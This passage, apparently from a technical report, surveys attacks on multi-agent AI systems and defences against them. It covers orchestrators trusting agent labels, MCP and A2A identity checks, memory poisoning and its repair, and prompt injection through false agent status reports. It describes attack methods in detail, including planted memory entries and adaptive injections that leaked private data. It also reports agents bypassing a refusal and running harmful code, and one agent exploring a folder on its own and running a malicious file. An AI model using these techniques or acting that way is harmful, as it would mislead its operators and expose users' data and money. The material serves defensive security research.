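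A description may also name the model behind an agent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) reports how such labels affect an orchestrator's choices. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks based on 30 scenarios, such as a clean-up tool that deletes too much. In each task the orchestrator directs four agents and cannot change files itself, so it must decide which agent to trust with the work. Three of the agents serve the user, and the fourth has private instructions to ignore the risk, carry out an attack or seek more control.

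The orchestrator sees a label for each agent that gives the model's name, its tier ("frontier" or "efficient"), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Some tasks show true labels. Others swap two model names, or reverse the tiers or family relations, but leave the underlying models unchanged. A third group of tasks hides the labels.

The orchestrators were eight models, a stronger and a cheaper one from each of the GPT, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families. All eight ran in OpenCode, a program that lets a model direct agents, and some also ran in two similar programs, OpenClaw and Pi. These 16 combinations of model and program produced 27,826 valid runs. The next table gives the percentage of OpenCode tasks in which the risky agent reached each stage, first with true labels and then with altered ones.

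| Stage reached by the risky agent | Family relation reversed | Model names exchanged | Tiers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator consulted it first | – | 21.9 → 33.5 | 12.3 → 33.9 |
| It received work | 62.3 → 77.7 | 64.2 → 79.1 | Little change |
| Orchestrator adopted its advice | 55.4 → 70.4 | 56.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Its advice governed what was done | 18.1 → 25.3 | – | 14.6 → 18.5 |

The paper reports that reversing the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response, from 25.9% of tasks to 74.6%. This is hard to reconcile with the table, in which the risky agent received work in 62.3% of tasks even under true labels. The increases at later stages, between 4 and 15 percentage points, are a safer guide to the size of the effect.

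Even these increases may not come from the labels alone, because the tasks with altered labels often also used different agents. In one example from the paper, the version with true labels has agents from four model families, while the altered version has four copies of one model. Mao and colleagues attribute the shift to the label, but it could also come from the change in agents. Running the same four agents under both sets of labels would isolate the labels' effect.

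### Whether the orchestrators checked

Orchestrators often acted without an independent check. A check was complete before the orchestrator acted in 46.8% of tasks in OpenCode, 37.0% in Pi and 19.0% in OpenClaw. False labels did not make orchestrators noticeably more careful. They chose something to check in about 84% of tasks, whether the model names were correct or swapped.

When another agent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in 72% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. Rates for individual systems ranged from 48% to 100%, but they may be based on few runs, since the benchmark's statistics list only 760 runs in which a risky agent kept its authority after a contradiction.

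Late corrections were much less effective than early ones. When the orchestrator consulted all four agents and received contradicting evidence, the risk still spread in 13.4% of the tasks it corrected before the first action and 56.5% of the tasks it corrected afterwards. Once an agent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The table shows the harm left at the end, which a language model judge scored from 0 to 100.

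| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the agents' identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove the agents' identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

They favour hiding identities, which improved 20 of the 24 recorded scores, including awareness of the risk. But it reduced the final harm in only one of the three programs, and neither of the other defences reduced it reliably. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

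Proving identities increased the harm in all three programs, though only trivially in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to proof making a label more persuasive. The label described the model accurately but gave no information about the agent's instructions, and bad instructions make an agent dangerous even if its model is good.

### Registration and identity in MCP

Tools under the current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. The specification's tools page, however, advises keeping a person in the loop (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

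A server can attach hints to its tools, such as a label saying that a tool only reads data. The Model Context Protocol rules for tool definitions require applications to treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol project explained that this is because a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. The project recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a restricted environment) wherever an operator needs a guarantee.

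Most of the identity features in the July version protect logins. For example, an application must check which login service issued a response, and cannot reuse one service's credentials at another. These rules help keep credentials away from impostors, but they don't check whether a tool's description is accurate. The release notes mention no signatures for tool descriptions. In August, the Model Context Protocol roadmap made agent identity a priority. A working group is also designing "server cards", which would let an application learn about a server before connecting to it.

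The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an official registry where suppliers can list their servers. The registry was still in preview at the end of November 2026. MCP's instructions require a supplier to prove control of a GitHub account or an internet domain, which determines the names the supplier can use. For example, the GitHub user alice can publish under io.github.alice, and the owner of example.com can publish under com.example.

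This keeps strangers from publishing under alice's name, but they could still register a similar name. The registry also does not scan code for security problems. The Model Context Protocol project leaves scanning to the sites that host the code and to marketplaces that reuse the registry's listings.

The ownership checks have also had faults. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes a fault that made the registry accept certain packages without checking who owned them when an outside service was too busy to respond. An operator building a private registry should make it refuse a listing whenever a check cannot finish.

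### Signed agent cards in A2A

An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists the required fields, including the agent's name, description, version, skills and connection addresses. Signatures are optional. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, from Agentic Portal, lists signature verification as a feature of that version.

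As with signed tool calls, the supplier puts the card into a standard form before signing it, and the client does the same before checking the signature against the supplier's public key. The Agentic AI Foundation explains the steps in its guide to the protocol.

*Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, points out that the card is the client's only source of information about a remote agent. Someone who altered the card could redirect calls to another machine, remove a login requirement or list abilities the agent lacks. A signature lets the client detect such changes by a third party.

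An attacker can still remove the signature, as with tool calls, and the client may accept the unsigned card unless it already knows that the supplier signs its cards. The signature can also specify where to find the key, so a client that accepts any location would accept a card that an impostor signed with their own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises operators to decide which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when a key is revoked.

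### A genuine signature on an exaggerated claim

Suppose the vendor of the office assistant's document-reading agent publishes a signed card stating that the agent extracts prices from quotes in any format. The vendor is a real company and the signature is genuine. The agent reads ordinary PDFs well but often misreads scanned pages, which the vendor never tested properly.

The next table puts the four questions from the network cases to the signature and to the other checks the firm could make.

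| Check | Who sent it? | Unaltered? | Authority? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the card | Yes, the holder of the vendor's key | Yes | Yes, to describe its own agent, if the firm has tied the key to the vendor | No |
| Testing | No | No | No | Partly, for the kinds of document tested |
| Pinned version | No | Yes, the code matches the tested version | No | No, but earlier test results still apply |
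| Allowlist | No | No | Only the firm's permission to use the agent | No |
| Reputation | No | No | No | Weak evidence from other customers |

*SOK*, a survey of attacks on agents' supply chains, argues for restricting which tools agents can use based on the tools' cryptographic provenance rather than "semantic likelihood" (how well a tool seems to fit the task). Checking provenance would keep out impostors but not this vendor.

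Testing could expose the exaggeration. In this made-up example, the firm runs the agent on 200 old quotes whose prices it already knows.

| Type of quote | Number | Read correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PDF | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Scan | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| All | 200 | 178 | 89% |

The overall figure of 89% would hide the problem, so the firm should test each claimed ability separately. If an agent makes no errors on n documents, the firm can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of 99% accuracy would therefore take about 300 scans without an error. Testing is better at finding unintentional weaknesses than malice, because a hostile agent could behave well until the test is over.

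Test results apply only to the version tested, so the firm should pin that version. Docker (2025) does this for the MCP servers it builds, tying each one to a specific state of its source code. The firm should also save the approved description, because Li, Cui and colleagues found that a tool can load its description from the supplier's server while running. Pinning works less well for an agent that runs on the vendor's machines, because the vendor can change the model without changing the card. The firm would have to retest such an agent regularly.

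An allowlist applies the test results by permitting the agent for PDFs and sending scans to a person. Ordinary software can enforce part of this, because Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests sent over the web have carried the tool's name in a separate header since July. A gateway can therefore block unapproved tools without reading the request's content. A short list may also improve the orchestrator's choices, since the MCP project observes that models tend to choose tools less well as the number of tools grows.

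Reputation can help the firm decide which agents to test first. But other customers may never have used the agent on scans, and the vendor's reputation may come from a different product.

After testing, the firm can replace the vendor's description with its own, so that the orchestrator reads "ordinary PDFs only" instead of "any format". Separate software can verify the card's signature and then hide the vendor and model names from the orchestrator. This would still protect against impostors without showing the orchestrator names it might give too much weight, though Mao and colleagues did not test that combination.

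## Keeping false entries out of persistent memory

A firm can replace a vendor's description with its own because it has few vendors and their descriptions rarely change. But an agent's memory grows every day, and usually nobody reads the new entries. For example, the office assistant may save a note from a sales brochure that the purchasing manager wants delivery within ten days, then apply it to every later purchase.

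### From a brochure to a purchase

Suppose the assistant opens the brochure for some other reason, and its model selects the delivery time to be remembered. The memory software may shorten the note or merge it with others on the same subject before storing it. When the manager asks about pumps weeks later, the software retrieves the note because it resembles the request, and the model uses or ignores it. A false entry must get through all these steps to do harm, so a defence can act at any of them.

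A false memory, like a forged answer in a DNS cache, can be reused many times after being accepted once. But a DNS record has a fixed form and applies only to its own name, whereas a memory entry is free text that the software may reword and retrieve for any request that seems related. A resolver can also recheck a record with the domain's own server. The manager could confirm a delivery preference in the same way, but much of what an agent remembers has no authoritative source.

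DNS records also expire, while many memory entries have no expiry date or lose the one they had. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document with payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. If the memory system keeps the instructions but drops the date, the agent may pay the wrong account in July.

An agent's memory is also harder to repair than a DNS cache. An operator can empty a suspect cache because the resolver will fetch the records again, but emptying an agent's memory erases what the agent has learned.

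### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text reaches an agent's long-term memory. The agent may obey an instruction to remember something, even if the instruction came from a web page. It may follow a standing policy in its system message, such as saving anything relevant. When a conversation gets too long, the agent may store a summary of it. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, called a skill.

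They trace the danger to nine weaknesses:

| Where | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Model | It cannot reliably tell instructions from content |
| Model | It loses track of which source a statement came from |
| System message | The policy on what to save is vague |
| System message | The instructions for summarising do not separate trusted from untrusted sources |
| Software | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and storage |
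| Software | Text from all sources shares one context |
| Software | Outside text can influence when the agent summarises |
| Software | Nothing inspects a new skill |
| Software | An agent that refines its own skills may build on a bad step, because it treats every run without an error as confirmation |

The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 hostile test cases. It was run on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The reported "attack success rate" measures only how often the false entry reached memory. A separate figure gives the share of stored entries that changed the agent's response in a later session.

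| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks: entry stored | 34% | 67% |
| All attacks: stored entry changed a later response | 17% | 65% |
| Plausible false facts: entry stored | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| Plausible false facts: stored entry changed a later response | 5.9% | 42.1% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of false facts that got all the way through: about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and puts its memory into the system message at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues note that using memory freely helps agents with long tasks, but they did not measure how much usefulness OpenClaw loses.

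### Storage, retrieval and use

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed hostile text through five memory systems. In the main experiment, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 series of tasks, such as banking or travel planning. One tool result in the first task contained the attacker's text, and after that the attacker did nothing. The paper defines these measures:

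- The insertion rate is the share of runs in which memory held at least part of the text after the first task.
- The retrieval rate is the share of all later tasks for which the software retrieved at least part of it.
- Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.
- Run-level reach is the share of runs in which that happened at least once.

With simple, unrefined text, run-level reach peaked at 45.70% and task-level reach at 21.02%, both for a system called A-MEM.

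The chance that the text affects a given later task is a product:

P(acted on) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

The paper reports the first and last factors. The middle factor is roughly the retrieval rate divided by the insertion rate, because the retrieval rate already includes the runs in which storage failed. Multiplying the two rates would count those failures twice. The estimate is rough because the runs differ in length. For Mem0, the middle factor is 56.70 / 60.75 ≈ 93%, and the product of all three is 0.61 × 0.93 × 0.14 ≈ 8%.

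| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | Product | At least once in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 91% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 98% | 88% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 99% | 66% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 93% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti (graph of relations) | 98% | 34% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

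Mem0 and Graphiti both end up at 8%, but for different reasons. Mem0 often loses the text when it extracts facts. Graphiti stores the text but usually returns only relations between things, which may not include it. Operators can decide which step to work on by finding out which factor is large.

In four of the systems, only about a quarter of retrievals changed what the agent did, and *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) also found that agents do not always accept what they retrieve. Operators shouldn't rely on this, because when Yang and colleagues refined the text for each memory system, the share of retrievals that Letta's agent acted on rose from 24% to 64%. Peak reach rose to 71% of runs and 46% of tasks.

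The product applies to a single task and cannot be extended to a whole run by treating the tasks as independent. If each of seven later tasks independently had an 8% chance of a bad action, 44% of runs would have at least one (1 − 0.92⁷). Mem0's runs averaged between seven and eight later tasks, but only 15% of the runs were affected. The bad actions must therefore cluster in a few runs, so an operator who finds one should look for more by the same agent.

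### Why filters miss false facts

Dash and colleagues tested four defences designed for prompt injection. The best of them, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to inspect incoming text. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable signs, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. Another filter caught 23% of all attacks and flagged 53% of the harmless examples. Adapting the filters to memory attacks improved some slightly but made PromptArmor slightly worse.

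*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested statements whose only fault was that they were false. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term recall, Karunanidhi added three short conversations that gave a wrong answer. These 360 entries made up only 1.2% of the memory, but they cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. The memory product in the test, Aegis, comes from Karunanidhi's own company and screens each entry in four stages. The screening rejected none of the false entries, although with its best settings it caught 83% of a standard set of indirect prompt injections.

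A better filter would have the same problem. If delivery takes thirty days, a filter cannot detect that the entry "delivery takes ten days" is false without checking another source. The size of the drop generalizes less well, because the attacker knew the questions in advance and could write entries to match each one.

### Ranking memories by source

If a filter can't recognise false entries, the software can at least prefer entries from trusted sources when it retrieves them. Aegis does this with a weighted sum:

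score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + other terms.

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. If the other terms are equal, an outside entry ranks above a trusted one when its advantage in similarity exceeds

0.7 × wₜ / wₛ.

With the default weights, this margin was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false entries reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the ranking had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights from 0.15 and 0.60 to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544, and tested three kinds of memory.

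| Contents of the memory | Accuracy without ranking by source | Accuracy with the stronger weights |
|---|---|---|
| False entries are the only outside content | 30% | 47.5% |
| False entries and harmless outside content | 32% | 70% |
| No attack, but the true answers came from outside | 86% | 4% |

The 70% overstates how well the defence works. None of the harmless outside content contained an answer, so hiding it also removed distractions. In the last row, the defence used the same weights and hid every true answer, though the system responded in nearly all those cases that it didn't know.

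Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work for a sum of this kind, since any weight strong enough to stop the attacker also excludes legitimate outside content. The conclusion rests on arithmetic and two tested settings. The suggested alternative, a limit on how much of the retrieved text may come from outside, is untested. An assistant that compares suppliers' quotes depends heavily on outside facts, so its operator should test any source ranking on questions that only outside documents can answer.

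### True records that teach the wrong lesson

Besides inserting false entries into memory directly, an attacker can corrupt the evidence the agent uses to form its own entries. Some of these attacks don't require any false records. For example, if a pump supplier delivers quickly in quiet months, the assistant may conclude from accurate records that the supplier is always quick.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) compared five kinds of interference on six models, counting only questions that a model answered correctly both without memory and with a clean memory. The table shows how often the interference changed multiple-choice answers to the attacker's choice for the most and least resistant models.

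| What changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A false entry went straight into memory | 20% | 91% |
| Fabricated records replaced some of the evidence | 19% | 79% |
| True records came from different circumstances | 47% | 71% |
| The agent kept a one-sided selection of true records | 52% | 84% |
| The agent processed the same true records in a different order | 37% | 95% |

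Claude Sonnet 5 resisted most of the false entries and fabricated records, but a one-sided selection of true records misled it about half the time. Checking each record for accuracy would not have helped, but showing the model all the records would have. With the full set, it kept to the right behaviour in 94% of these cases, although it then also had more evidence to learn from.

Pan and colleagues tried five existing defences on DeepSeek V4 Flash. A keyword filter had no effect. The best defence, A-MemGuard, lowered the average attack success rate from 58.8% to 50.6%, mainly by reducing the effect of record order, but caused errors on 2.4% of questions that the model had answered correctly before. The researchers chose which records the agent kept and in what order. An outsider may be unable to do that in a real product, so the figures measure how easily the models were misled by someone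 who already had that control.

### Reference material for security agents

Agents also retrieve from collections that other people write. Security agents, for example, look up public write-ups of software flaws. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave such agents a false write-up and checked whether their plans depended on it. In some cases an agent dismissed a real flaw, which could lead a defender to leave it unfixed.

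Agents rejected false claims that the source code in front of them contradicted, but nearly always accepted false claims about the behaviour of software they could not inspect. In a test on 11 real flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about the three well-known ones but accepted those about seven of the eight that became public after its training. It rejected the claim about the eighth, which an earlier model had accepted, because it knew enough about the program.

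Park and colleagues present this pattern as a three-level scale of how checkable a claim is. They assigned the real flaws to levels partly by whether the agent had believed the claim, so the scale's good fit with those results is weaker evidence than it looks.

In five test cases where the agent could fall back on source code, telling it to mark claims it could not verify reduced acceptance from 100% to zero or nearly zero. Retrieving several write-ups helped when a correct one existed, but there may not be one in the first days after a flaw becomes public. Park and colleagues advise sending a plan to a person if it rests mainly on a claim the agent cannot check.

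### Limiting who may write

The simplest restriction is to let only the user and a few named systems create lasting entries. The agent can still read other documents but keeps nothing from them after the session. Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules about what an agent may save, and OpenClaw's lower rates suggest that restraint helps.

Models that avoid saving planted entries can also fail to save genuine facts from outside sources. Motwani (2026) measured this in *Ask, Forget, Repair* with six models, each acting as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most cautious and saved only 6% of the planted items, but it also saved only three of eight genuine payout accounts that suppliers had sent. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight. With no defence or attack, in 4% to 5% of requests these two models could not find a detail they needed.

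Filters also have drawbacks. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations without attacks. One used a model to judge whether to trust each retrieved memory. It withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and a reviewer found good reason for only two of 50 sampled decisions. It used 3% more tokens and had no detectable effect on accuracy, though the test could have missed a change of about three points. A check on sources showed no drawbacks only because the test data treated every message as the user's, so the check never blocked anything.

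### Labels that survive summarising

A label showing where an entry came from is useful only if it stays attached when the software rewrites the entry. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an untrusted source can be hidden. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, a trusted tool may pass on an outsider's text, or several planted entries may seem to confirm each other.

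Louck's remedy sets the label when the text arrives, according to the channel it came through. Anything derived from the text then inherits the lowest level of trust among its sources:

trust(new entry) = min(trust of each source).

A summary of a web page is as untrusted as the page itself, however reliable it sounds. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this principle by basing an entry's authority on the platform's own records rather than the summary's wording.

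Under Louck's scheme, untrusted entries can inform an answer but cannot trigger a payment, a change of settings or a transfer of data unless two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves the specific action. In tests on eight models, attacks that hid their source succeeded 47% to 68% of the time against three other types of defence, and never against this one. With the scheme, agents completed 96% of legitimate tasks, the same as with no defence. When Louck removed the route for confirming outside information, the completion rate fell to 77%.

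These results assume that the initial labels are correct. If an attacker takes over a tool that the system trusts, the false entry gets a trusted label. The scheme also does little to stop wrong answers, so it would not have prevented the accuracy loss that Karunanidhi measured.

### Confirmation before consequential use

Motwani compared two ways of using source labels, showing them to the model and enforcing them in software. When software enforced the labels, an untrusted memory could not start an action, and the software asked the user to confirm any outside value before using it in a payment or transfer. The simulated user approved one in ten bad requests.

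| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Labels only | Enforced | Correct without involving the user, no attack: before → after enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% → 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% → 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% → 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% → 86% |
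| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% → 86% |

Labels alone were almost enough for four of the models. Operators can't rely on this, because an update may change how a model treats labels.

All six models ended at 86% because the test included 15 genuine facts from outside, and each required one exchange with the user when an action first depended on it. The software then treated the fact as the user's own statement, so 15 of the 105 relevant requests (about 14%) needed an exchange. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts there are, not on how often the agent uses them. If the same 15 facts served 1,050 requests, only about 1.4% would need an exchange. Real use would require more exchanges wherever facts change, as prices do.

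Labels without enforcement were more disruptive for the cautious models. The software merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject and gave the merged entry the lower trust label. The model then asked the user the same question again. Gemini completed only 70% of requests without involving the user. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate solved this problem, so a system that uses the lowest-trust rule should not merge them.

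Confirmation also depends on the person confirming. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time. Motwani used fixed, simple attacks and no real users, and notes that a real user might check the false value against the same email that planted it. A firm can reduce that risk by having staff check a new bank account against its own supplier records or call the supplier on a number it already has.

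### Expiry and separate stores

Expiry limits how long a false entry can stay in memory. In Motwani's test, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions unless the user confirmed them. Three models that had lost no details without the defence failed to find the detail they needed in 1% to 4% of requests with it. The right expiry period depends on the fact being stored. A price quote, for example, usually includes an expiry date, which the memory software should store in its own field so that it isn't lost when the entry is summarised.

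Giving each user a separate store keeps one user's false entries away from the others. The separation has to cover caches as well as notes. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, showed that one user's queries could change other users' answers through a shared cache, even after the system had discarded the misleading text. Separate stores do not protect a user who opens a hostile document. They also prevent colleagues from benefiting from what the agent has learned, a loss that Zhu and colleagues did not measure. A firm could instead keep a shared store that only named staff can write to.

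### Undoing the damage

After finding a hostile document, an operator needs to remove everything the agent learned from it. When Motwani tried this without source labels, between 67% and 93% of the planted items the agent had saved remained, because its notes did not record where they came from. Adding labels let Motwani remove all of them, but each label covered a whole session, so any genuine facts from that session would have been deleted too. Motwani did not count how many genuine entries were lost.

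Chen and colleagues counted such losses by asking agents to clean up their own poisoned memories. They tested 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. In 56% of cases, the agent removed the false content and kept every genuine memory it needed.

Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because agents copy what they retrieve into new notes. Yang and colleagues' figures show that in A-MEM, about 40% of the later retrievals of the attacker's text included such a copy. *memorywire* (2026) reports that source records and rollback were the best ways to restore a poisoned store, while filters for suspicious content did little better than doing nothing. The *memorywire* team also wrote the benchmark it used.

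Studies disagree about how well deleting false entries restores an agent's behaviour. In *MemPoison* (2026), more than 90% of poisoned responses became clean once the researchers deleted the false entry and ran the request again. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which several methods deleted all the false memories, but the agent still gave a wrong answer. It recovered only after repeating the steps that had relied on those memories. The results may differ because of how much work the agent had already based on the false entry.

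An operator therefore needs a log of where each memory entry came from and which tasks used it. The operator can then delete the hostile document's entries and everything derived from them, and rerun the affected tasks. The log also shows which payments and orders relied on those entries. Staff have to deal with these one by one, since restoring the memory does not cancel an order.

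## Testing whether outside content can redirect an orchestrator

A false memory affects later tasks. Outside content can also redirect a system during the current task by changing what the agents report to the orchestrator about their work.

### Results and status reports

Triedman and colleagues separate the content that agents produce, which they call data, from the messages that coordinate the work, which they call metadata. In the office assistant described earlier, the document-reading agent might return both:

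| Message from the reading agent | Kind | What the orchestrator uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| The second pump costs €4,100 | Result | The comparison and the draft reply |
| The third quote would not open | Error report | Whether to retry, call another agent or carry on |
| Two of the three quotes are done | Progress report | Whether to wait |

A false price makes the draft wrong, but a false error report can lead the orchestrator to call an agent that the task never needed, perhaps one that can run programs. The orchestrator usually can't check a report except by querying an agent again, and it can't ignore reports because it needs them to recover from real errors.

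If a document contains text that resembles an error report, an uncompromised agent may pass that text to the orchestrator as its own error report. This can happen because status reports travel on the same channel as the content, as AT&T's switching tones travelled on the same channel as callers' voices.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted component that uses its own authority to carry out someone else's request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case that gave the problem its name. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the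 write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had permissions from both the user and the company, but no way to indicate which it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a token for the output file, and did not have one for the billing file.

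An orchestrator acts with the user's authority, but it also acts on reports that may contain text from outsiders. If that text includes an unauthorized request, origin authentication would not catch it, just as it would not catch a route leak, because the sender of the report is genuine.

### The 2025 tests on three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested this weakness in three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They ran AutoGen with three orchestrators: Magentic-One, which keeps a record of the task's progress; Selector, which does not; and a round robin. They ran Crew AI with its default orchestrator and MetaGPT with Data Interpreter. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

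In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a malicious web page. An attack counted as successful if the system tried to run the attacker's program. The researchers ran every combination of two versions of the user's request and three formats for the false report ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of orchestrator and model. They also tried three older prompt injection templates and had the user ask for the harmful action directly.

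| Orchestrator | Malicious web content | Older injection templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The averages in the first column, from 45% to 64%, are approximate. Simple averages of the paper's figures for each model range from 49% to 77%. Results for individual pairings ranged from 2% to 100%.

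The strongest evidence that the way the agents worked together caused the failures comes from GPT-4o. It carried out none of the direct requests, yet the web content succeeded against it in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. The two Gemini models' failures are weak evidence about orchestration, because these models never refused the direct requests and carried out about 40% of them.

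A security team that tried only the older templates would have judged these systems almost perfectly safe. The round robin's result also shows that a fixed order of agents is not enough to protect a system, because each agent still reads part of what the others wrote and decides how to respond.

In AutoGen, attacks still succeeded in 27% to 36% of runs when the agents could read the content only from an image. A filter that scans only a page's text would miss that content.

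### When one agent refuses

Several systems went ahead even after an agent had recognised the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code it returned but reported success, and the orchestrator acted on that report and ordered the agent to run the code. A refusal protects the system only if the software treats it as a reason to stop, because an orchestrator that treats it as one more failed step looks for another way to finish the task.

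In one failure without a misleading request, an AutoGen system described a harmless file, then explored the folder on its own, found a malicious file and ran it.

### Attacks on the plan

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks by what they damage. Attacks on planning integrity change which apps the system selects, attacks on execution integrity corrupt how it carries out the plan, and attacks on availability stop it from finishing.

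They demonstrated all three on IsolateGPT, a system that runs each app in its own sandbox to contain hostile ones. A planning model reads the user's request and the apps' descriptions, then lists the apps to use. A second model calls them one at a time, reading each output before it chooses the next step. The researchers installed two apps that estimate taxi fares, one honest and one hostile. A false description made the planning model leave out the honest app. Hostile output made the second model report an inflated fare for the honest app. In another test, hostile output made the second model stop before calling the honest app, so the user saw only a technical error.

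The sandboxes kept the apps apart, but text from both still reached the models that made the decisions. These were demonstrations rather than repeated trials, so they give no success rate.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) adds two aims to the list. An attacker might get the orchestrator to send compliance work to a coding agent that lacks the necessary safeguards, or might keep a compromised task from ending.

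### Leaking data despite access control

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could steal private data through an orchestrator. The system had one agent that queried a staff database and another that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. When the user lacked the right privileges, the database agent could not access the private table or learn that it existed.

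This stopped direct attacks, so the researchers designed an adaptive one. The attacker planted text in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question. The agents then had that user's access. When the attack succeeded, they used it to email the private data to the attacker, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

The researchers ran ten attacks, each in two versions, with five ordinary questions and three database sizes. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. The next table gives the average number of queries per successful leak, with ranges covering the three database sizes.

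| Model | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest, no leaks on the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Keeping the database's structure secret helped only a little, and its size made no consistent difference.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record depended on the attacker's goal. In a variant without the email agent, the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table. The attack failed when Claude Sonnet 4 ran the database agent alone, but succeeded about once in 78 to 500 queries when an orchestrator was added. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's training had made it cautious with suspicious email addresses, though they did not test this.

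They also point out that a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose a 100-person company's data within five days. This assumes that each person makes one query per day and that every query has the same exposure as in the test. The chance of at least one leak in 500 queries would then be 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. In practice, many queries would come from people without access or would not involve the planted text.

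### Four frameworks with and without checks

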